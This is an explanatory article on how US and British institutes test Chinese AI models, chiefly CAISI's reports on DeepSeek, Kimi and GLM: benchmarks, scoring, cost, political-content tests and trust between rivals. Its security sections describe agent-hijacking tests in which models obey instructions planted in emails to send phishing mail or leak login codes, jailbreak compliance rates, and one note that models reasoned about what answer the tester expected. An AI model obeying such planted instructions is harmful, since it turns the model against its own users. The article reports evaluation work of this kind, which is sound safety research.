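# How governments test rival nations' AI models, and what would make the results trusted

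## What it means for one country to test another's AI models

Several governments now run public bodies that test AI models, including some from rival countries. The best documented cases are American and British tests of models built in China. Each test produces a technical report on how well the model writes software or breaks into computers, how readily it helps with dangerous requests, and how it compares with the testing country's leading models. Officials, companies and journalists then use the figures to argue about who is ahead and whether a foreign model is safe to use.

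The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and by November 2026 it had become CAISSI. Its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also maintains Inspect, the testing software that CAISI uses. In China, several bodies share the work. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's equivalent of the foreign institutes. CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, tests Chinese models, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in one study, described in the newsletter Import AI.

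For many Chinese models, the public has no safety evidence unless an outsider produces it. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model, as China Economic Review (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*. Nine had such a result at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The companies may have tested models without publishing the results. The figures also pool more than five years of releases, so they are a poor guide to what the companies do now.

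Testing inside China does not give outside readers enough information about Chinese models. CAICT published risk ratings of 15 models from three Chinese companies in July 2025, but most of its reported results do not name the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In July 2026, the authorities had only started to build a state-led safety benchmark, as Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. Meanwhile, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report of 20 November on Chinese AI that the models were already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

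### How an evaluation works

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, is a convenient example because CAISI published most of the test settings.

The evaluator first decides what to measure and then chooses tasks, usually in the form of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used nine benchmarks to measure the model's capabilities in cyber offence, software, science and mathematics. A benchmark is less useful when it is saturated, meaning that the good models all score near the top. On one set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the five models that CAISI compared scored between 97% and 100%, so the results give almost no information about their order. Questions may also have leaked into a model's training data, which inflates its score. Evaluators call this contamination. The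 International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States and Britain but not China, advises in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* that keeping questions or answers private lowers the risk. CAISI has a private benchmark, PortBench, in which the model must rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language and then pass hidden test cases.

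Next the evaluator runs the model. A language model on its own only produces text, so for longer tasks the evaluator wraps it in a scaffold, software that lets it use tools, see the results and try again. CAISI used a standard scaffold from Inspect and gave each PortBench task a budget of one million weighted tokens. (A token is a fragment of a word. Tokens the model writes count in full, and those it reads count for much less.) Dozens of smaller settings can also affect scores. When CAISI left out a prompt format that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10%. CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public set of software repairs, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores for the same models, probably because of differences in prompt, scaffold and budget.

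The International Network says that scoring must always be the same for all models, but that prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, since a prompt that suits a model badly gives little information about its ability. This is sensible advice, but evaluators must still decide how much effort to put into getting the best out of each model, and a suspicious reader will want to know whether the foreign model got the same effort as the domestic one.

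Evaluators then score the results. Some tasks can be scored automatically, for example by checking whether the rewritten program passes the hidden tests. Others need a judge, now often another language model, and the International Network wants evaluators to check a sample of its judgements against human ones. The resulting score is an estimate. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 on PortBench, give or take 4.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, scored 43.8, give or take 5.4. A difference that small could easily be chance. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 60.7, give or take 4.0. Its 19-point lead over GLM-5.2 is about three times the combined margin of error, so it is probably real. Statisticians are still refining how to calculate such margins. NIST has proposed a method that it says is often more precise, and illustrated it with 22 leading models on three benchmarks.

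Few readers know what a score of 41.7 on PortBench means, so testers compare it with the scores of reference models. CAISI combines its benchmark results, using a statistical method borrowed from exam scoring, and looks for an earlier model of about the same strength. Its main finding was that GLM-5.2 performs much like OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

None of this follows a settled standard. CAISI wrote in its January 2026 draft guidance on benchmark testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

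### Open-weight and closed models

Whether a foreign institute needs permission for all this depends on how the developer releases the model. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it with enough hardware. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran it on cloud servers it controlled. Z.ai had no say in the test, could not see the questions, and could not swap in a different version halfway through.

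A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and users reach it through the developer's service. A foreign institute may be able to buy access, but the developer can refuse the account, log the questions, change the model between runs or withhold its strongest version. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models that are most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

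In practice, the difference between open and closed models favours American evaluators. Chinese laboratories adopted open weights early, in the scramble after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek*. But the strongest American models are closed. CAISI can download a leading Chinese model at will, and it also has more access to American models than the public does. For its capability tests, it used versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with some of their protective filters switched off. A Chinese institute has no obvious way to get those versions.

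Access can also change over a model's life. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it judged the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of further testing, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Outside testers depended on Z.ai for access until those two weeks ended.

A downloaded model may differ from the one people use. CAISI warns that tests run through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users.

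### Four kinds of measurement

Governments that test foreign models measure capability, safeguards, security against attack and political content, often in the same report. Some of these findings are much harder for a rival to dispute than others.

Capability tests come closest to being objective. A Chinese and an American engineer would agree on whether a program passes its hidden tests. They might disagree about whether the chosen tasks represent "software engineering" or whether the budget was fair, but once they have fixed the tasks, settings and budget, the score is a fact about the model.

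Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train some into the model (model-level safeguards) and add others around it, such as filters that screen questions and answers (system-level safeguards). To test them, CAISI gave each model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first unaltered and then inside a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get round refusals. Deciding what a model ought to refuse is harder than counting its refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits for no stated harmful purpose. Security researchers do such work legitimately every day, so one evaluator may consider the lack of refusals a safeguard failure while another considers it useful.

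The comparison between countries is also awkward. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level filters on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models without any, as someone who downloads them would run them. The results fairly represent those two ways of using AI, but they are a weaker guide to which developer takes more care, because the test didn't cover any filters Z.ai applies on its own service. For any open-weight model, a refusal rate gives only a lower bound on misuse, because a user who has the weights can remove the refusals.

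Security against attack concerns harm to the model's own user. The main example is agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent, a model acting on someone's behalf, drops its task and follows them instead. Each trial clearly succeeds or fails. CAISI set up a simulated office, chose the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each model, and never hijacked GLM-5.2 with them. An automated system that invents new attacks had more success. GLM-5.2 resisted it longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones, though CAISI measured this on a single attack scenario. A claim that a model is secure is always less certain than a claim that it is not, because a successful attack proves a weakness to anyone who can watch it happen, while a failed one shows only that these attacks, with this much effort, did not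 work.

Tests of political content are different in kind because they depend on the evaluator's political judgment. In its test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, CAISI reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the model goes along with in its answers to a set of questions. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and close to nothing in Spanish and Arabic. The difference between languages is informative, and another laboratory could check it using the same questions. But CAISI wrote both the questions and the list of talking points, and it had enlarged them since its previous report, so the scores in the two reports are not comparable. A Chinese institute could compile a list of Washington's talking points and score American models by the same method. Even if both sides calculated their scores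 correctly, neither government would accept the other's list as neutral.

### Correct results and accepted results

A result is correct if another competent laboratory would get the same number using the same model, tasks and settings, and if that number supports the claim based on it. A result is accepted if the rival country treats it as settled, even when that country would prefer a different answer. Neither guarantees the other. For example, two governments could both be wrong if they agreed on scores from a public benchmark that both countries' models had seen in training.

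The results of such tests are hard to get accepted because the evaluator's government has a stake in them. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI models with the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove. The first group of recommendations in the committee's joint report is headed "Build the American Alternative". A finding that Chinese models are weak or unsafe helps that cause, but so does a finding that they are strong, because the report argues that America has no competitive open-weight model of its own. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists representing US interests abroad among the centre's duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. None of this shows that anyone adjusted a score, but it gives readers in Beijing or Jakarta a reason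 to want to check the results.

A foreign laboratory could repeat most of CAISI's capability tests on GLM-5.2, because the model's weights and eight of the nine benchmarks in the report are public. The exception is PortBench, a software benchmark that CAISI built and keeps private, and the report's sharpest disagreement depends on it. Z.ai says that GLM-5.2's coding ability falls roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replies that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which it describes as uncontaminated. CAISI may well be right. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by about 12 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 19 on PortBench. Contamination of the public test would produce that difference, but so would a harder private test, and nobody outside CAISI can look at the PortBench questions to find out which explanation is correct. CAISI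 also keeps private its hijacking test and its sets of dangerous questions on hacking and biology. This secrecy protects the tests from contamination but also prevents a rival from verifying them.

When both sides can run the same test, their results sometimes agree. To check its own installation of GLM-5.2, CAISI reran two benchmarks for which Z.ai had published scores, a set of graduate-level science questions and a mathematics competition, and reproduced the company's figures. These scores mattered little, though, since all five models in CAISI's comparison scored above 90% on the science questions.

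## The first US government report on DeepSeek, September 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had set off a surge in the use of Chinese AI that January. It was the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with the leading American models by a government agency, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). President Trump's AI Action Plan had required CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models.

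CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others that it had built with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service. The results therefore describe the downloadable models and provide little information about DeepSeek's own app.

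NIST's announcement compares DeepSeek with different American models from one finding to the next, and some of these comparisons are much fairer than others. It uses "the best U.S. model" for capability, a single cheap model for cost, "U.S. frontier models" for hijacking, and "U.S. reference models" for harmful requests and politics. The DeepSeek model also changes, from V3.1 for capability and cost to R1-0528 for security.

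### Capability

CAISI found that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks". Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and published its scores alongside the earlier models' scores. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
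|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 82.2 | 83.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
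| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

The "over 20%" is a ratio, which is easy to misread as a difference in percentage points. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, so Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks, a gap of 12 percentage points. GPT-5 solved only 15% more than V3.1. The "over 20%" understates the American lead in cyber, where the best American model solved over 80% more tasks than V3.1 on both benchmarks.

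The gap was smaller outside software and cyber tasks. V3.1 scored within about a point of the best American model on MMLU-Pro, and it beat Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics contests. But it was 14 points behind GPT-5 on OTIS-AIME, so it would be too strong to say it had reached parity.

The fairest comparison for someone choosing a model to download is between V3.1 and gpt-oss, since both are open-weight. V3.1 did better on six of these eight benchmarks, and gpt-oss did better on the two cyber ones. The announcement's key findings don't include this result.

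In *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (2025), Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, who follow open models in the newsletter Interconnects, compared CAISI's scores with DeepSeek's own. They found the scores close on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and a third question-answering benchmark. CAISI's score was much lower on SWE-Bench Verified, which they blamed on a weak harness (the scaffold around the model). They concluded that CAISI had understated DeepSeek's ability on one of the benchmarks that matter most to developers.

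Lambert and Brand are probably right about the score itself. CAISI later acknowledged in its report on GLM-5.2 that its results on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. In the DeepSeek report, it attributed such differences to agent set-ups, token budgets, tools, chance and variations in the dataset, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. But a weak scaffold usually lowers the American scores as well. It distorts the gap only if it suits one model worse than another, and Lambert and Brand do not show that it did. A better scaffold could most plausibly close the gap on SWE-Bench Verified, because that is the smallest of the three software and cyber gaps in the table. The cyber gaps of about 30 points are harder to explain by a weak scaffold.

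### Cost and popularity

CAISI calculated that one American model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach similar performance across 13 benchmarks. This was a surprise because DeepSeek had a reputation for being cheap. CAISI measured the cost of completing the tasks rather than just comparing price lists, which is the right approach because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs more tokens or more attempts.

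According to CAISI's figure, a buyer who wanted roughly V3.1's performance could get it more cheaply from an American company in September 2025. The heading above this finding was broader: "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". CAISI based it on one American model, chosen because it was in the same performance class. The calculation did not include GPT-5 or Opus 4.

News outlets then misreported the 35% saving. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) applied it to American models in general. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more, but if GPT-5-mini costs 35% less than V3.1, V3.1 costs about 54% more than GPT-5-mini.

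The comparison also dated quickly. In the same week as the report, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which CAISI had not tested. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site and not a strong source, reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis said DeepSeek's newer models cut prices by more than half. If V3.2-Exp used as many tokens as V3.1 and performed as well, a cut of that size would have made it cheaper than GPT-5-mini. By May 2026, NIST was reporting that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than its American reference model on five of seven benchmarks.

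CAISI's figures on popularity are weaker still. It reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but R1 only came out that month, so the starting point was low. Lambert and Brand compared CAISI's cumulative download counts with their own and found large differences, which they traced to choices about what to include. For example, CAISI's total for OpenAI included GPT-2, which predates ChatGPT. Automated downloads can also add ten million or more to a single model's count, and Lambert and Brand filtered out such spikes.

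CAISI's other figures on adoption are mixed. V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model handled in its first month, Ticong reported. But CAISI wrote in its Kimi evaluation that Kimi's downloads after a month were 10% of R1's at the same age and less than 5% of gpt-oss's, so people downloaded gpt-oss at least twice as often as R1 in the first month after release. Use of Chinese models was growing, but CAISI's data do not show them overtaking American open models on every measure.

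### Hijacking and harmful requests

CAISI's security findings were the most serious for anyone planning to build on DeepSeek. To test for agent hijacking, CAISI used AgentDojo, a public framework that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, was on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

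The absolute rates are more useful than a ratio of 12, which could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, two very different risks. In one test, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of attempts, against 4% for the American models, according to Ticong. Daily Security Review reported that in another test, V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model sent none. These gaps are so wide that the exact ratio CAISI chose for the headline matters little.

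When CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 also complied with far more overtly malicious requests than the American reference models did, 94% compared with 8%. This comparison is less even than the hijacking one, because OpenAI and Anthropic can add system-level filters around GPT-5 and Opus 4 that a downloaded DeepSeek model lacks. As with GLM-5.2, the figures are therefore weaker evidence of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

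The best comparison would again be gpt-oss, since it is American and comes without a provider's filters. Eric Hartford, an American developer of uncensored models, calls it "hilariously easy to jailbreak" in an essay attacking the report. CAISI's announcement does not list the American models behind the 8% average. Ticong gives a range of 5 to 12% for their compliance. If gpt-oss was among them, CAISI's data contradict Hartford, at least for this technique. If it was not, the 8% describes only closed models, and his suspicion that the real divide is between open and closed models remains plausible.

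### The political test

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This finding depends more on human judgement than the others do.

No standard test existed, so CAISI made its own. The test had 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. CAISI scored the answers by whether they agreed with a list of party talking points, as it later did when testing Kimi.

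Somebody therefore had to decide what counts as a party narrative and which narratives are inaccurate. In the announcement, CAISI doesn't name the people who made those decisions or the graders. In July 2025, Reuters reported on a memo showing that State and Commerce Department officials were putting standard lists of questions to Chinese models in Chinese and English and scoring the answers, according to The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*. CAISI's test may well have developed from this work, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and says that other agencies helped to build its private benchmarks, but no public evidence confirms the link.

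Authorship matters because "inaccurate" covers both false statements and disputed political positions. Historians can show that the claim that nobody died in Beijing in June 1989 is false. But governments disagree about whether Taiwan is part of China, and an American official who marks the claim that it is as inaccurate is applying American policy. A score that combines the two kinds of statement can't show how much of the gap comes from falsehoods.

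The absolute numbers are also smaller than "four times" suggests. According to Ticong, V3.1 went along with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3% for the American models. That makes V3.1 about twice as likely to do so in English and four to six times as likely in Chinese, so English-speaking and Chinese-speaking developers would have reason to draw different conclusions.

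The effect of language was clearer in the Kimi evaluation, where Kimi scored nearly four times as high in Chinese as in English. Its Chinese score matched that of R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. CAISI labels these results "censorship", but it measures agreement with talking points. Refusing to answer doesn't count as agreement, so a heavily censored model could still score low. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, describes a 2026 study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in which Chinese models refused 30 to 60% of 145 sensitive questions and Western models at most 3%.

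Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI models, designed its study differently. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of open-ended questions to Chinese, American, European, Canadian and South Korean models. He asked them in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, using both the simplified characters of mainland China and the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. He scored each answer from −1 to +1 for "pro-China lean" and let readers choose how to count refusals. He also stated his criteria, so a Chinese official would know what they were, even while rejecting them. An answer leans towards China if it agrees with official Chinese positions, if it makes the Chinese government look good by Western liberal-democratic standards, or if it sides with state authority.

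Ozerov confirmed part of CAISI's finding. Chinese models gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English, as did most American models, though the differences were much smaller. But he found that some Chinese models criticised their government harshly. When he asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, its answer began with "Yes" and listed the documentation. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated official Chinese narratives. Most of the recent Chinese models, except DeepSeek's latest, rarely refused a question, so their lean appeared mainly in the content of their answers.

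Small changes in the set-up affected the results, and a single national score does not show this variation. Chinese models were generally less favourable to China when told that an American company was using them, or when run as coding agents. When Ozerov forced the models to answer only yes or no, some results changed substantially, and the models reasoned more often about what answer the tester expected.

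The language effect also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a model's bias. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that a study in *Nature* found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, which presumably neither OpenAI nor Anthropic intended. Some of DeepSeek's lean in Chinese may therefore come from the available Chinese text, and some from deliberate training to satisfy Chinese rules. CAISI's score cannot separate the two, although the large gap between Chinese and American models in the same language suggests that the text is only part of the explanation.

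Not every study finds that a model's answers depend on the language of the prompt. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, given more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, answered almost identically in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. This result may differ from others because finished chatbots can carry filters that downloaded models lack. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency examines models from ten Chinese companies in *Guided Intelligence* and concludes that using such chatbots increases exposure to official Chinese narratives, including on subjects like religion and culture.

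CAISI's finding that Chinese models repeat Beijing's positions more often than American ones, especially in Chinese, is well supported. But the factor of four would change with a different list of questions and talking points.

### "American AI dominates"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results in much stronger terms than CAISI did. "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," he said in NIST's announcement, and he added that this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI called its results preliminary. It wrote that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model" on any task or in general, and that its measurements had known "methodological limitations", as MeriTalk reported.

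Some of this is the cautious wording that a standards agency uses whenever it names commercial products, and CAISI did say plainly that DeepSeek lagged. "Far behind" is a fair summary of the results on cyber tasks and hijacking, but not of those on science and general knowledge. The claim that relying on foreign AI is unwise is a policy judgement, which none of the benchmarks could establish. Lutnick attached it to the test results, which gave foreign readers a reason to discount the measurements too.

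The report's American supporters mostly used it to argue for policies they already favoured. Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios, and Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies called Chinese models "Huawei on steroids". Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security institute, accepted the security findings but disagreed with Lutnick about how far DeepSeek lags. In FDD's *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), he stressed DeepSeek's "dramatic progress" and its near parity in science and mathematics. CAISI's scores support his point about progress, since R1 had solved 25.4% of SWE-Bench Verified and V3.1 solved 54.8%. Burnham concluded that existing chip export controls were insufficient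 and that Washington should broaden them.

Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government appears to have replied to the report in public.

CAISI's page on the Kimi evaluation, published in December 2025, has a different tone and no statement from Lutnick. CAISI called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release and saw "growing depth" in China's AI sector, but rated the model only a modest improvement on V3.1 and still behind the leading American models. The scores can be read slightly more favorably. Kimi scored nearly 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench, though no higher on Cybench, and it outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics contest.

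### Hartford's objections

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* makes the broadest attack on the DeepSeek report, calling it "a political hit piece disguised as science" and arguing that its purpose was to protect American companies from free competition. Hartford acknowledges that he has a financial stake in open models and also supports them on principle.

He wrongly complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. One of the four American models, gpt-oss, was open, although adding Meta's Llama or France's Mistral would have made the comparison more informative. He also wants CAISI to have tested early American models such as GPT-3, arguing that they were easy to jailbreak too. They probably were, but a company choosing a model in 2025 had no reason to consider GPT-3.

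Hartford is more convincing when he separates the downloaded weights from DeepSeek's app. The app sends a user's prompts to servers in China, while the weights on a user's own computer send nothing. He is right that CAISI showed no backdoor or spyware in the weights, and that readers could easily confuse the two cases when an announcement about downloadable models warned of risks to national security. But he goes too far when he invites readers to run DeepSeek at home, watch their network traffic and see that nothing leaves the machine. This test would not reveal the weakness that CAISI measured, which is hijacking. Once the user gives the model an email account or a web browser, an attacker can hijack it and make it send out passwords, even if the model runs locally.

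His complaint about "secret benchmarks" applies to only part of the report. Tom's Hardware lists eight public tests that CAISI used, including SWE-Bench Verified, GPQA and AgentDojo. CAISI has also published its version of Cybench, the 40 hacking challenges where GPT-5 had its largest lead. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that British, Australian and EU testers later used that code in a joint exercise on two open models. Outsiders can therefore check the cyber gap, one of the report's most important results. The complaint is much stronger against the political test, because its score depends largely on the choice of questions and talking points.

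Hartford's best point is that CAISI never tested American models for American bias. It asked both American and Chinese models the questions about China, which gave it a baseline, but it had no matching questions on subjects where the US government has an official position. CAISI's task under the Action Plan was to look for foreign influence, which explains the omission, but the comparison is still one-sided. CAISI can say that DeepSeek's models repeat Beijing's narratives more often than American models do, but it has no evidence on whether American models repeat their own government's narratives in the same way.

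## The US evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and its eight-month gap

On 1 May 2026, seven months after its first report on DeepSeek, CAISI published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a test of the company's new open-weight model. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable publicly available American models. CAISI read DeepSeek's own benchmark scores as implying a gap of only about two months.

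The eight-month figure means that the best American models reached V4 Pro's level about eight months before V4 Pro came out. It doesn't predict how long DeepSeek will need to match today's best models. CAISI combined each model's results into a single ability score, then compared the dates at which American and Chinese models reached a given score.

### From test results to an ability score

A plain average of benchmark results would be misleading, because 40% on a hard test can show more ability than 90% on an easy one. CAISI therefore used an approach inspired by item response theory (IRT), a method from exam scoring that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In CAISI's version, the AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

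p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The chance rises towards 100% as ability exceeds difficulty and falls towards zero as ability drops below it. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

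CAISI then put the abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary.

If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. V4 Pro scores 460 points lower, which divides those odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. At odds of 1 to 14, V4 Pro should solve the same task about 7% of the time. Opus 4.6, 261 points below GPT-5.5, should solve it about 18% of the time.

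The 7% applies to single tasks of that difficulty. On an easier task that V4 Pro solves 96% of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 99.7% chance, so two models can score almost the same on an easy test even when one is far more capable.

CAISI chose the 1PL version of IRT because it is the simplest and predicts results well. It assumes that each model has one general ability and that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. When two models attempt the same tasks, their scores depend only on the weighted number of tasks each one solves, not on which tasks those are.

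V4 Pro does not fit the assumption of a single ability very well. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead, so it should do better on everything, but V4 Pro scored higher on four of the nine benchmarks CAISI listed. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that IRT can also reveal unexpected patterns in a model's answers, such as failing easy tasks but solving much harder ones. CAISI did not publish a check like this for V4 Pro. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) warns more generally that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions these methods assume. CAISI had 35 models to work with, many from the same few companies, while an exam board may have thousands of students.

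### From a score to months

To convert scores into time, CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date and drew one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI explained that a model counts as frontier if it outscores every earlier model from the same country, and that the lines start with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to reason at length before answering.

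The release dates offer a simpler check on the eight-month gap. CAISI found that V4 Pro performs much like GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026, about eight and a half months later.

GPT-5.5, released the same week as V4 Pro, scored 460 points higher in CAISI's evaluation. If that lead corresponds to eight months, one month is roughly 57 points. CAISI's margin of error is 28 points for each model, or about 40 points for the difference between them, which is less than a month. The choice of tests can matter more than this statistical error. If a different set of tests raised V4 Pro's score by 100 points, the gap would shrink by almost two months.

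### The nine benchmarks

CAISI reported these results, in percent. It had no ARC-AGI-2 score for GPT-5.4 mini because of technical problems.

| Domain | Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (partly estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | private | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
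| Science | FrontierScience | public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | semi-private | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |

V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics and was 5 or 6 points behind in science. It did much worse on three tests: PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hacking challenges) and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles). It trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 points on these three tests and 4 points on the other six.

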